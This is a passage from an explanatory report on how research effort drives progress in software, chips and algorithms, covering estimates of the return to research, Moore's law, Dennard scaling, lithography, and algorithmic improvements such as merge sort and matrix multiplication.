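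The record contains a jump in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to judge positions. The researchers therefore used a statistical model that allows occasional large gains, and chose the exponents that made the observed history most probable. They estimated λ at 0.39 (standard error 0.08), β at 0.48 (standard error 0.07), and the return to research at 0.825 (standard error 0.15).

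Dividing the growth rates would have given a very different return of 2.4, since efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and testing by 23 per cent. That method is valid only when growth is on a steady long-run path, and Stockfish's apparently was not. The fitted exponents imply that testing that grows by 23 per cent a year can sustain improvement of only about 19 per cent a year. On that reading, the program was improving much faster than its testing could support in the long run, so a forecaster who extended the 55 per cent trend would be too optimistic even if testing continued to grow.

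In this case the data favour a model in which effort matters (p = 0.004). The researchers also fitted models with and without effort to the first 80 per cent of the record and compared them on the rest. The later data were about 16 times more probable under the model with effort, which they considered a slight advantage. They had not ruled out reverse causation. Volunteers may offer more computing time when the program is already improving quickly, in which case a correlation between tests and progress would overstate the effect of the tests.

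For each of four other kinds of software, they had only an average rate of improvement, and they measured research effort by the number of people publishing on the subject. They started with a deliberately vague assumption, that the return to research had a 90 per cent chance of lying between about 0.03 and 37, and then updated it using that one average rate.

| Software | Period | Efficiency doubles every | Return to research | 90 per cent range |
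|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Logic-puzzle solvers (SAT solvers) | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

The ranges exclude uncertainty about whether the equation is right and whether authors are the right thing to count. The high figure for logic-puzzle solvers needs particular caution because the study behind it found that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, and Erdil and colleagues converted this finding into a doubling time by using the two-year doubling time from Moore's law. Forethought regards computer vision as the most relevant of these fields to advanced AI, but warns that the average quality of researchers may have changed over the period,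 which counting authors would not detect.

The individual exponents are very uncertain. For computer vision, the central estimate of β is about 1, with a 90 per cent range from 0.2 to 4. If effort stopped growing, progress would take more than four years to slow to half its speed with a β of 0.2, and about three months with a β of 4.

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, tried to avoid the identification problem by comparing research teams with each other instead of comparing years. They collected 151 computer vision models, published between 2012 and 2021, that either sort photographs into categories or locate objects in them. For each model, they recorded the computing it used and how much more accurate it was than the standard models of its time. Teams that publish in the same year can draw on roughly the same published knowledge, so differences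 between their results should come from differences in people and computing.

The hard part was measuring the ability of each research team. The researchers trained a neural network on 49,251 machine learning papers to use the authors' past records to predict each paper's citations and the standing of the journal or conference that published it. The network had to compress everything it used about the authors into a single number, which served as the measure of the team's ability.

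In the main analysis of 136 models, 1 per cent more computing went with 0.15 to 0.18 per cent faster progress, and 1 per cent more human ability went with 0.28 to 0.30 per cent faster progress. The two exponents add up to a λ between 0.42 and 0.47, so doubling both inputs would raise the rate of progress by 34 to 39 per cent. This λ is close to the 0.39 for Stockfish, but the agreement may be partly luck, because the measure of ability has no natural unit and it is unclear exactly what doubling it would mean.

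The measure of progress also differs from algorithmic efficiency. A team that trains an existing design with more computing usually gets better accuracy without having discovered anything, so part of the effect of computing comes from building a bigger model. Comparing teams within a year doesn't help estimate β, because they all start from the same stock of knowledge. For their growth projections, Besiroglu and colleagues assumed a β of 0.5, in line with their survey of earlier studies.

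Their result shows how much counting only researchers could leave out. If the exponents are right, a laboratory that spends its budget efficiently would put between 29 and 44 per cent of it into computing, whereas equipment takes between 3 and 20 per cent of research spending in most American science and engineering fields.

### A model based on combining ideas

Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, explain exponential progress without using the effort devoted to a particular technology. They begin with a worldwide pool of working ideas that inventors in every field can use. The Wright brothers, for instance, borrowed the idea of continuous balancing by the rider from bicycles and the idea of controlling roll with the wing tips from birds.

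In the model, each idea is paired with one other idea each year, so a pool of N ideas produces N/2 attempts at a combination. Each attempt succeeds with probability P. The pool therefore grows by a factor of 1 + P/2 each year, which is a continuous rate of ln(1 + P/2). If a quarter of attempts succeed, the rate is 0.118 a year. Growth is exponential because each new idea can also be combined with others.

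This can't continue forever with a fixed set of basic ideas. If each basic idea can appear only once in a combination, 5 of them allow 31 combinations, 10 allow 1,023 and 20 allow about a million. In the model, science therefore supplies new basic ideas, while technology supplies the instruments that science needs. In simulations that began with 5 basic ideas and received new ones slowly, the pool repeatedly ran out of combinations, and its average growth rate fell from 0.118 to between 0.04 and 0.06.

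Technologies draw on the same pool of ideas but improve at different speeds, because some designs can make better use of new ideas. One reason is that parts interact more in some designs than in others. If changing one part of an engine affects three others, an idea that improves the part may make the whole engine worse, in which case the designers cannot use it. The other reason is that performance scales differently with size. Shrinking a chip's features by a given percentage raises the calculations it performs per unit of volume by about three times that percentage, because more transistors fit and each works faster. For a combustion engine, the same percentage change in size brings roughly the same percentage gain or less.

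Basnet and Magee conclude that a technology's growth rate equals the growth rate of the pool, multiplied by the technology's scaling factor and divided by its number of interactions, counting each part as interacting with itself. If the pool grows at 0.118 a year, a technology with a scaling factor of 3 and one interaction would improve at 0.35 a year, while one with a scaling factor of 1 and three interactions would improve at 0.04. Measured rates for 28 technologies range from 3 to 65 per cent a year, so differences in design could plausibly account for much of the spread.

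Effort still matters in this theory because every idea gets a chance to combine every year, so the number of attempts must grow as fast as the pool. Basnet and Magee acknowledge that growth would otherwise be "choked off", and cite the exponential growth of patents and research spending as support. If the world's inventors stopped increasing their attempts, the pool would gain the same number of ideas each year instead of the same percentage. After ten years, the fast technology in the example would have improved about 11-fold, compared with 34-fold on the old trend. That is very similar to the stalled example in Jones's equation.

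The two accounts resemble each other for a reason. If the number of attempts grows at a steady rate, the pool eventually grows at that rate too, and each technology improves at that rate multiplied by its scaling factor and divided by its interactions. A technology's design therefore determines its return to research. The accounts differ, however, in whose effort counts. In most applications of Jones's equation, progress in chess programs depends on work on chess programs. For Basnet and Magee, it depends on the combined effort of inventors everywhere, so adding people to one field changes little.

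### Telling the two accounts apart

Basnet and Magee rely on an earlier study by Benson and Magee, which compared the 28 technologies and found no correlation between their rates of improvement and either the number of patents in each field or the rate of patenting. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because both their account and Jones's allow for a field's size not to predict its rate of improvement. On a steady path, Jones's equation relates the growth of a technology to how fast effort grows, not how large it is, so a large field with a stable workforce should improve slowly and a small but rapidly expanding one should improve quickly.

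A more informative comparison would be between technologies with similar scaling factors and interactions but different growth in research effort. Those whose research expanded fastest should have improved fastest if the field's own effort matters, while all should have improved at about the same rate if only the shared pool matters. Scaling and interactions would have to be measured without using the rate of progress. Basnet and Magee say a proper test needs reliable scaling factors for at least ten technologies, and they had two. Chips improve about seven times as fast as combustion engines, and the scaling factor for chips is three to four times as large.

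Their test of interactions is hard to interpret. They report a positive correlation between interactions and rates of improvement and present it as support for the model, but the model predicts a negative one. This may be a wording error. If it isn't, the result is evidence against the model.

The most convincing evidence would come from a sudden change in the effort going into one field, for reasons unrelated to the field's prospects. If a volunteer who supplied a third of Stockfish's testing computers left because of the cost of electricity, Jones's equation with the fitted λ would predict that progress slows by about 15 per cent, while Basnet and Magee's model would predict almost no change. Erdil and colleagues looked for such an outside cause for Stockfish but could not find one with enough data.

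The chess record so far gives some support to each side. The connection between testing and progress suggests that a field's own effort matters. But the neural network behind the 2020 jump came from programs for shogi, the Japanese form of chess, and a count of Stockfish tests does not include the work of developing that network.

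## How computer chips depend on research

Moore's law began as a claim about manufacturing cost. Gordon Moore published it in a trade magazine while running the research laboratories of Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip maker. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) explained that putting more components on one piece of silicon spreads the cost of the silicon and its packaging, but also makes a defect more likely. In any given year, the cost per component is therefore lowest at a particular number of components per circuit. That number was about 50 in 1965 and had been doubling every year. He expected it to reach 1,000 by 1970 and 65,000 by 1975.

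In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) recalled that he had simply extrapolated a line through a few points, starting with a single transistor in 1959. He also doubted that the trend depended on new science, writing in 1965 that manufacturers could reduce the number of defective circuits without any fundamental research because "[o]nly the engineering effort is needed."

Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) divided the 65,000-fold growth in components per chip since 1959 into three factors. Chips had become about 20 times larger, and finer lines let manufacturers fit about 32 times as many components into a given area, which together explained a 640-fold increase. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called circuit and device cleverness, which mostly meant wasting less of the chip's surface. The densest memory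 chips now had so little wasted space that cleverness could add at most another factor of four.

By Moore's figures, larger chips and finer lines would by themselves double the number of components every 1.7 years. He forecast that the pace would slow to about one doubling every two years by the end of the decade, which is the version of Moore's law people quote today. Over ten years, the old rate would have given a 1,000-fold increase, while the new one gives a 32-fold increase. Moore predicted the slowdown because he knew which source of progress was running out, and he could not have predicted it from the past trend alone.

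Moore predicted in 1965 that the number of components per chip would double every year, and in 1975 that it would double every two years. Neither article predicted that computers would double in speed. The 18-month doubling time often attributed to Moore came from his Intel colleague David House, who combined the growing number of transistors with their growing speed to forecast performance. Transistors per chip, operations per second and operations per dollar are separate quantities, though for about thirty years they rose together.

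### Why smaller transistors used to be faster

The reason they rose together appears in the scaling rules of Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor k and reduce its voltage by the same factor. The transistor then switches k times as fast. The power it uses is roughly

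power = C × V² × f

where C is the electric charge it stores per volt, V is the voltage and f is the number of switches per second. C falls by k, V² falls by k² and f rises by k, so power falls by k². Since k² times as many transistors now fit in the same area, the heat from each square millimetre stays the same. If k is 1.4, each new generation has twice as many transistors, each 40 per cent faster, and runs no hotter. Without this relation, packing in more transistors would eventually have melted the chip, as The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) points out.

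The rules failed because the voltage could not keep falling. A transistor turns on at a threshold voltage and leaks a little current when it is off. Lowering the supply voltage without losing speed requires lowering the threshold too, and at room temperature, each 60 to 100 millivolt drop in the threshold increases the leakage about tenfold. Shrinking the transistor does not improve this relation, which depends on temperature. By the mid-2000s, the supply voltage had stopped falling, at about 1 volt. The insulating layer inside each transistor was also only a few atoms thick, and current had begun to leak through it.

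If V stays fixed, C still falls by a factor of k and f still rises by k, so each transistor uses as much power as before, and a chip with twice as many transistors gives off twice the heat. Even at a constant clock speed, heat per unit area rises by 40 per cent in each generation. Designers therefore stopped raising clock speeds, put several processors on one chip, and left parts of it idle. The clock speed of Intel's desktop chips had risen more than 200-fold between 1985 and 2004, from 16 megahertz to 3.8 gigahertz. By 2024 the fastest ones ran at about 6 gigahertz.

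Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, measured the effect with standard tests of central processors, mostly in servers. Improvement on single tasks slowed after about 2005, but the number of tasks a machine could finish in a given time, which benefits from extra processors, kept growing at its old pace until about 2015. Overall, performance rose about 100-fold between 2000 and 2023. Doubling every two years would have produced a nearly 3,000-fold increase over that period, so a forecaster who used transistor counts as a stand-in for speed would have overestimated the gain by a factor of about 30.

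Specialists had plenty of warning. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* quotes an early technical paper which says that leakage below the threshold "does not scale as desired". It also describes a 1995 paper, co-written by Dennard, that gave guidelines for shrinking transistors up to 2004 and had a subsection on the threshold problem. Research on smaller transistors continued to succeed after 2004. But using more transistors to calculate faster now required rewriting programs so that their parts could run at the same time, which is a different kind of research.

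### Counting the researchers

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), Bloom, Jones and colleagues made the best-known estimate of the research effort behind Moore's law. They collected the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers from around the world. For conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung, they used patents to estimate how much of the research concerned semiconductors. They then divided the total by the earnings of American graduates to get an effective number of researchers.

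That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8 per cent a year, and the version published in 2020 also gives the 18-fold figure. They assumed that the number of transistors on a chip grew at a steady 35 per cent a year over the same period, the continuous rate that corresponds to doubling every two years. Research productivity, measured as percentage growth per researcher, therefore fell 18-fold, halving about every ten years. Because growth is assumed constant, productivity must fall exactly as fast as effort rises, so the fall isn't a separate discovery.

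Dividing 35 by 6.8 gives a return to research of about 5, far above the estimates of roughly 1 to 1.5 for most kinds of software and about 0.3 for the American economy overall. Output per researcher still fell quickly because the industry hired so many researchers. Bloom and colleagues attribute this hiring to the enormous demand for better chips.

The return in the last column is the 35 per cent growth in transistors divided by the growth in research effort, so it depends on whose research is counted.

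| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Growth per year | Return to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Only the share of each firm's research that matches its semiconductor patents | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| All research at chip firms, with less weight on conglomerates and memory makers | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel alone | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |

The last row mostly reflects the growth of Intel, which did 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971. The other three rows suggest a return between about 4.6 and 7.3.

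The baseline matches the earlier example of a hiring freeze, which used a λ of 1 and a β of 0.2. In that example, ten years without new researchers gave a 14-fold improvement instead of 33-fold. A λ of 0.4 and a β of 0.08 would fit the steady record equally well, but the improvement during the freeze would be about 22-fold. The return would also be different, at about 3, if output were measured by processor performance, which grew about 20 per cent a year after 2000, instead of transistor counts, and effort still grew at 6.8 per cent.

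### Objections to the count

In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) first object to the definition of an idea. Research productivity fell 18-fold if one idea adds a fixed percentage of transistors, but rose about 64,000-fold if one idea adds a fixed number, because chips were gaining far more transistors each year in 2014 than in 1971. This is a good objection to the title of Bloom et al.'s paper, but it doesn't affect the return to research, which is calculated from only the two growth rates.

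Their objection to the measure of effort matters more for forecasting. They start with the 8-fold rise in the table, which leaves out research unrelated to semiconductors. They halve it, assuming that half of the remaining work went into products such as sensors and solar cells. Then they suppose that software companies hired away the best engineers, so that the typical chip researcher dropped from the top 0.25 per cent of ability to the top 0.75 per cent and produced a quarter as many ideas, which cancels the rest of the increase. Finally, they assume that ageing companies became twice as hard to work in, which means that effort fell overall.

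Guzey and his co-authors don't believe that research effort stayed flat. They present the calculation to show that plausible corrections could add up to a very different number. If effort had stayed flat, transistor counts would have grown exponentially without any extra research, and a forecaster could safely ignore hiring and budgets.

In a reply printed with the essay, Bloom and his co-authors asked whether anyone thinks the world had no more researchers of constant quality working on Moore's law in 2005 than in 1975. They also argue in their paper that spending already adjusts for talent, because weaker researchers earn less. Guzey and colleagues doubt that pay follows talent so closely. Steve Wozniak earned $25,000 at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, shortly before he designed Apple's first computers, and that was only 22 per cent more than the average male graduate earned. Their criticism of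 the wage adjustment is fair, but their own result depends on a fourfold fall in talent, which they assume without any measurements of chip engineers.

The blog Nintil tried a different count, using only TSMC, which manufactures chips for other companies, and its equipment suppliers. These companies work on fitting more transistors onto silicon and leave circuit design to others. Their spending rose 15-fold between 1995 and 2015, or about 8-fold after adjusting for wages. Nintil notes that the original paper has a similar 8-fold rise, but over 43 years instead of 20. Adjusted spending therefore grew by about 10 per cent a year, and the return to research is a little over 3.

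All these counts leave out people who improve chips without working for a chip company. Bloom and his co-authors acknowledge this outside help but say it can't explain the decline they found, since it would make chip researchers look more productive. They are right about the decline, but a forecaster who uses a return of 5 is crediting the industry with work that others did, in some cases decades earlier.

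### Thirty years behind one step

Chip makers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask, or reflecting it off one, onto a light-sensitive coating. Shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. In 1975 Moore expected electron beams or X-rays to eventually take over. Instead, the industry kept using ultraviolet light and had reached a wavelength of 193 nanometres by the early 2000s. The next big step was extreme ultraviolet light, whose wavelength of 13.5 nanometres is close to that of X-rays.

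Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and focus with mirrors. Ordinary mirrors hardly reflect it, so the machine uses mirrors with dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick. Even these lose about 30 per cent of the light at every reflection. Physicists developed them largely to study X-rays, including those from the sun.

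| Year | Step towards production |
|---|---|
| 1972 | Eberhard Spiller at IBM proposes mirrors made of many thin layers |
| 1986 | Hiroo Kinoshita, at the Japanese telephone company NTT, reports the first projected images to a sceptical audience |
| 1990 | Researchers at Bell Labs print lines less than a tenth of a micrometre wide |
| 1997 | Intel and other chip makers begin paying three American national laboratories to develop the method |
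| 2001 | The laboratories complete a prototype |
| 2006 | The Dutch company ASML ships trial machines to research centres in Belgium and New York |
| 2010 | ASML ships its first pre-production machine to a chip maker |
| 2018–2019 | Samsung and TSMC begin using the method to make chips for sale |

In the late 1990s, backers of extreme ultraviolet lithography hoped to use it in factories by the mid-2000s. The light source caused much of the delay. In ASML's machines, a laser hits 50,000 falling droplets of molten tin every second and turns each one into a plasma that emits extreme ultraviolet light. Around 2011 these sources delivered about 10 watts, but factories needed about 250. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to contribute €1.38 billion to ASML's research. ASML reached about 250 watts in 2017.

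During the delay, engineers found ways to make smaller features with the old wavelength. They put water between the lens and the silicon, which sharpened the image, and printed the finest layers in several passes. Transistor counts kept rising, so nobody could have told from the counts alone that the planned successor was more than ten years late. But these substitutes had limits. Intel tried to make its 10-nanometre generation without extreme ultraviolet light, and volume production slipped from about 2016 to 2019.

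This history makes the ratio of 35 to 6.8 hard to interpret, because the ratio compares growth in transistors with growth in research over the same years. Some of the progress of 2019 came from work done in the 1970s and 1980s, and much of that early work took place in public laboratories or companies that the research count doesn't include. If governments and companies had abandoned that kind of research in 1990, the chips of the 1990s would have been about the same.

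### Designing chips with chips

Intel's engineers drew the 2,300 transistors of its first microprocessor by hand in 1970 and 1971. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion, and nobody could design it without computers. Engineers now use programs to simulate circuits before building them, check them for errors and route the wires. Moore suggested in 1965 that design automation might turn a logic diagram into a finished circuit "without any special engineering". Mollick (2006) counts computer-aided design among the causes of rising chip density.

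Chip factories also need chips, because light blurs the finest patterns and software has to calculate a distorted mask that will print the right shape. Nvidia said in 2023 that calculating one mask for the H100 took two weeks on ordinary processors and one eight-hour shift on its graphics processors.

Better chips help engineers make better chips, and the estimate of β already includes the strength of this feedback loop. With a β of 0.2, doubling the number of transistors on a chip lets the same researchers add 2^0.8, or about 1.74, times as many transistors a year. Steady percentage growth would require twice as many, so progress still slows unless the industry hires more people. Cunningham and colleagues describe this exponent as "well below 1" across traditional industries, including semiconductors. The figure of 0.8 for chips is closer to 1 than that description suggests, though it depends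 on assuming that λ is 1.

Machine learning might strengthen the loop. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and their colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that a neural network could arrange the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, with results at least comparable to those of human engineers. The network places one block at a time and is scored on the estimated length and crowding of the wires. The researchers trained it on other chips before using it on a new one. Google used it to help design its AI chips.

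Other specialists questioned whether it was better than existing software. In 2023 Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego rebuilt the method and found that it usually did worse than a commercial program and worse than simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s that makes random changes and gradually becomes stricter about which ones to keep. Kahng retracted an admiring commentary he had written for *Nature* in 2021. Google's researchers replied that the San Diego group had skipped the practice stage and trained the network with far less computing. *Nature* investigated, left the paper in place, and published an addendum in 2024 with more detail about the method.

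Google's continued use of the system is decent evidence that its engineers find it helpful. But Google has not published a full comparison with the best commercial programs on its recent chips, so it is unclear whether the system beats them. Even if it were clearly better, it would speed up only one step in a design process that takes years, and would not help the factories, where most of the work on smaller transistors takes place.

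### How the forecast became a target

No chip company could keep up with Moore's law on its own. A new generation of chips needs lenses, light sources, chemical coatings, masks and measuring equipment from different suppliers, and a better lens is of little use until a coating can record the finer image. Each supplier has to start work years ahead, without knowing whether the others will be ready.

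The American industry addressed this in 1992 by writing a shared roadmap, which became international at the end of the decade. Committees set out what each part of the process would have to achieve in each of the next 15 years for the doublings to continue. They coloured a requirement red if nobody knew how to meet it in a factory. Universities and suppliers could see from the red areas what to work on. The Computer History Museum calls Moore's prediction a self-fulfilling prophecy for this reason.

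A trend that companies try to maintain is poor evidence about its own causes, so the steadiness of Moore's law doesn't show that it was independent of research effort. When progress threatened to slow, firms spent more to keep up, and the trend stayed steady while research budgets grew. A thermostat works similarly. It makes the boiler burn more fuel on cold days to keep the room at the same temperature, so fuel use and room temperature appear unrelated even though the boiler heats the room.

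The target made the forecast more reliable as long as companies could afford to pursue it and it was physically possible. In the late 1990s manufacturers even moved ahead of the roadmap, releasing a new generation every two years instead of every three. But even with a target, manufacturers couldn't keep lowering the threshold voltage, and Intel released its 10-nanometre chips late. The organisers published the last edition of the international roadmap in 2016, by which time only a few companies could still afford to build the most advanced factories. A successor run by the engineering society IEEE covers computing systems more broadly.

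### What a dollar buys now

Improvement in the price-performance of AI chips has not slowed as it has for ordinary processors. Epoch AI estimates that the price-performance of AI chips improved by 49 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, slightly faster than doubling every two years (41 per cent a year). Del Sozzo and Fleming's figures, which keep the number format fixed and cover a longer period, correspond to between 32 and 41 per cent a year. Coyle and Hampton found that the cost of computing in general was still falling quickly, but that the decline had slowed since the mid-2010s.

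Smaller transistors account for little of the recent progress. In 2023 Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, explained how the company had made a single chip about 1,000 times faster at running neural networks in ten years. He attributed a factor of 16 to shorter number formats, 12.5 to instructions that do more arithmetic at once, 2 to skipping zeros, and only 2.5 to newer manufacturing processes. These are Nvidia's figures for its own products, and they describe peak speed, which programs rarely reach. Still, they suggest that a forecast based on transistors alone would have missed most of the speedup.

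The shorter numbers also show that chip progress depends on research into AI. Nvidia could build hardware for 8-bit arithmetic because researchers had found that neural networks tolerate a lot of rounding. Some of the newest chips use 4 bits. Numbers can't get much shorter than that, so further gains at the recent pace would have to come from other improvements.

Higher spending explains most of the growth in the industry's total computing, as it does for the computing used to train single models. Between early 2023 and late 2025, quarterly chip sales rose 16-fold and computing per dollar rose roughly 3-fold, so buyers got nearly 50 times as much new computing per quarter. With flat spending, they would have got about 3 times as much, or less if lower sales had slowed the development of new chips.

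Some uses gain more than others. *Transformative AI and Compute* describes a fast lane, for calculations in enough demand to justify specialised chips, and a slow lane, for varied programs that have to run on general-purpose processors. Neural networks are in the fast lane. A scientist whose program can't use an AI chip well should expect her computing to get cheaper more slowly than 49 per cent a year, even if general-purpose processors and AI chips come from the same factory.

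## Algorithms for well-defined problems

Improvements in algorithms are easiest to measure when the problem stays the same. Sorting a list meant the same thing in 1950 as it does now, so researchers can compare an old sorting method with a new one by counting the steps each takes.

The simplest way to sort a list of n items is to compare every item with every other, which takes roughly n² steps. Merge sort, which John von Neumann devised in 1945, repeatedly splits the list in half until each piece holds one item, then merges the pieces in order. Each round of merging takes about n steps, and there are log₂ n rounds, one for each halving, so the total is about n log₂ n steps.

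| Items | n² steps | n log₂ n steps | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 10,000 | 100-fold |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | 20 million | 50,000-fold |
| 1 billion | 1 billion billion | 30 billion | 33 million-fold |

A computer that runs a billion steps a second takes about 17 minutes to sort a million items by comparing every pair, and about a fiftieth of a second by merge sort. If computers doubled in speed every two years, it would take about 31 years to get the same speedup from hardware alone.

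Computer scientists call this an asymptotic improvement, meaning that the number of steps grows more slowly as the problem gets larger. They usually ignore constant factors, which matter less as n increases. If each step of merge sort took ten times as long, the algorithm would still be 5,000 times faster on a million items, but slower on lists of fewer than about 60.

No future method that sorts by comparing items can repeat this gain. A comparison has two possible results, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k arrangements of the list. Sorting a million items this way therefore takes at least 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case, and merge sort never needs more than about 19 million. More research could save less than 3 per cent of these comparisons, unless it changes the problem. Counting sort, for example, avoids comparisons by assuming that the items are whole numbers from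 a limited range.

### How many problems have seen progress

In 2010 a panel of scientists advising the US president claimed that, in many areas, better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had. Its evidence came from a single kind of program, linear solvers. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) searched 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to find out whether linear solvers were typical. It grouped the algorithms into 113 families, one for each problem.

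The study included only methods that guarantee an exact answer, and counted a new one as an improvement only if it reduced the asymptotic number of steps in the worst case. The average family had eight algorithms but only 1.44 improvements after the first. The algorithms in one family find the run of adjacent numbers in a list that has the largest sum. For a list of n numbers, Ulf Grenander's original method of 1977 took about n³ steps. Two improvements in the next two years reduced this to n² and then n log n, and by 1982 Joseph Kadane had a method that took n. No method can do asymptotically better, because any correct method has to read every number.

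For each family, Sherry and Thompson divided the number of steps the oldest method needed by the number the newest needed, and converted the ratio into an average yearly rate. They compared this rate with the growth of processor speed on a standard test.

| Problem size (n) | Median family's improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
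| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Just under half of the algorithm families hardly improved, even on large problems, while 14 per cent improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year. Some of these large gains came from replacing a method whose number of steps grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If a method takes 2^n steps for n items, a computer twice as fast can handle only one more item in the same time, so faster hardware could never have made those problems practical at large sizes.

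These averages hide uneven progress. Hardware improved smoothly, but a typical algorithm family had one or two large jumps and no progress in between. Jumps have also become rarer: researchers improved 34 per cent of the families then known in the 1970s, and the share fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some methods had reached their theoretical limits, that researchers had already found the easier ideas, or that many had turned to approximate methods.

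The count probably understates what users gained. Sherry and Thompson record no improvement when one exponential method replaces another, because both would be impractically slow on a million items in the worst case. But practical problems are often much easier than the worst case, and programs can become far better at solving them without any change in the asymptotic number of steps.

### Progress in working programs

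Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, looked at working programs instead. She collected competition results, ratings and software tests from six areas, counting chess and Go as one area, game playing.

| Area | Pace | Hardware and software | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (SAT) | 5–15% a year in competitions | Mostly software, since machines changed little | Very uneven from puzzle to puzzle |
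| Chess | 50 rating points a year | About half each, but very uncertain | Smooth from the 1960s, then one jump in 2008 |
| Go | One handicap stone a year | About half each | Steady over several years, uneven from year to year |
| Factoring large numbers | 5.5 more digits a year | Unclear | Fairly steady |
| Physics simulations | Exponential | About half each | Unclear |
| Mixed integer programming (optimisation with whole numbers) | Speed doubled every year | All software, apparently tested on one machine | Some versions gained over five times as much as others |
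| Machine learning | Shrinking gains in percentage accuracy | No estimate | Varied by task |

Grace estimated that algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 per cent as much as hardware to progress in these areas. She warned that several of the examples had probably improved more than average. The physics results came from a report arguing for more spending on simulation, and mixed integer programming had attracted attention because it had improved so much. AI Impacts notes that its summary of her findings includes nothing after 2013, when progress in machine learning sped up.

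Measured progress on the logic puzzles can depend heavily on which puzzles are chosen. Among industrial and handcrafted puzzles that appeared in two consecutive competitions, solving times fell by an average of 19 per cent a year. João Marques-Silva, a researcher in the field, had published a list of puzzles chosen to illustrate fast progress. One of them took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, a 16,000-fold improvement, though it is unclear how much of this came from faster machines. No program he tested from 1994 to 2008 solved another puzzle on his list.

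Performance improved faster on difficult puzzles. It improved by 24 per cent a year on puzzles that had taken more than 100 seconds to solve, compared with 9 per cent on those that had taken less than a second. This is consistent with the gain from better methods growing with the size of the problem.

Grace found mostly gradual progress, while Sherry and Thompson found jumps, probably because they measured different things. A commercial solver combines many techniques, so its speed improves through a long series of small discoveries, whereas the asymptotic number of steps changes only when someone finds a fundamentally better method.

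### Multiplying matrices

Progress in matrix multiplication shows how much new methods depend on earlier ideas. Multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, is a large part of the work in scientific computing and training neural networks. The textbook method uses eight multiplications for two 2-by-2 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that uses seven.

If the entries of the matrices are a and b, the top right entry of the answer is a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. Strassen's method calculates it as a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) + (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂, which gives the same result and also takes two multiplications. But the method reuses both products in other entries and needs only five more to complete the answer.

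The entries can themselves be matrices, so a program can use the method repeatedly. For example, it can split two 4-by-4 matrices into 2-by-2 blocks and multiply them using 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. For matrices with N rows, the number of multiplications grows as N^2.81 instead of N³. With 4,096 rows, the method needs about a fifth as many multiplications, although it also needs extra additions.

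Later researchers concentrated on lowering the exponent. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd reached 2.376 in 1990, and by 2024 others had reached 2.3713. The exponent cannot go below 2, because the answer has N² entries. Most of the progress after 1990 came from analysing one of Coppersmith and Winograd's identities in more and more detail. In 2015 Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall proved that a wide class of such analyses cannot get below 2.3078, so going much further will probably take a new idea.

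Strassen's method is practical for large matrices, but Sherry and Thompson know of no working implementation of Coppersmith and Winograd's method or its successors, which have enormous constant factors. Even without those constant factors, lowering the exponent from 2.376 to 2.3713 would save only about 4 per cent of the operations for matrices with 10,000 rows.

Matrix multiplication seems to be unusual in this respect. Sherry and Thompson could count the actual steps, including constant factors, for the oldest and newest methods in 65 per cent of their algorithm families, and doing so hardly changed the measured improvement. They caution that constants are harder to count for complicated algorithms, which may also have the largest constants.

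Small matrices received less attention until computers began to search for methods. In 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to programs and automatic tests select the best ones. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) mentions an earlier announcement of a similar result. A method with 47 multiplications was also known, but only for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0.

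Dumas and colleagues then showed that the complex numbers were unnecessary. They found a change of coordinates that turns AlphaEvolve's method into one that uses only ordinary fractions. Mathematicians had known since the 1970s that such a change keeps the number of multiplications the same. In March 2026, *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* presented a version designed to be more accurate.

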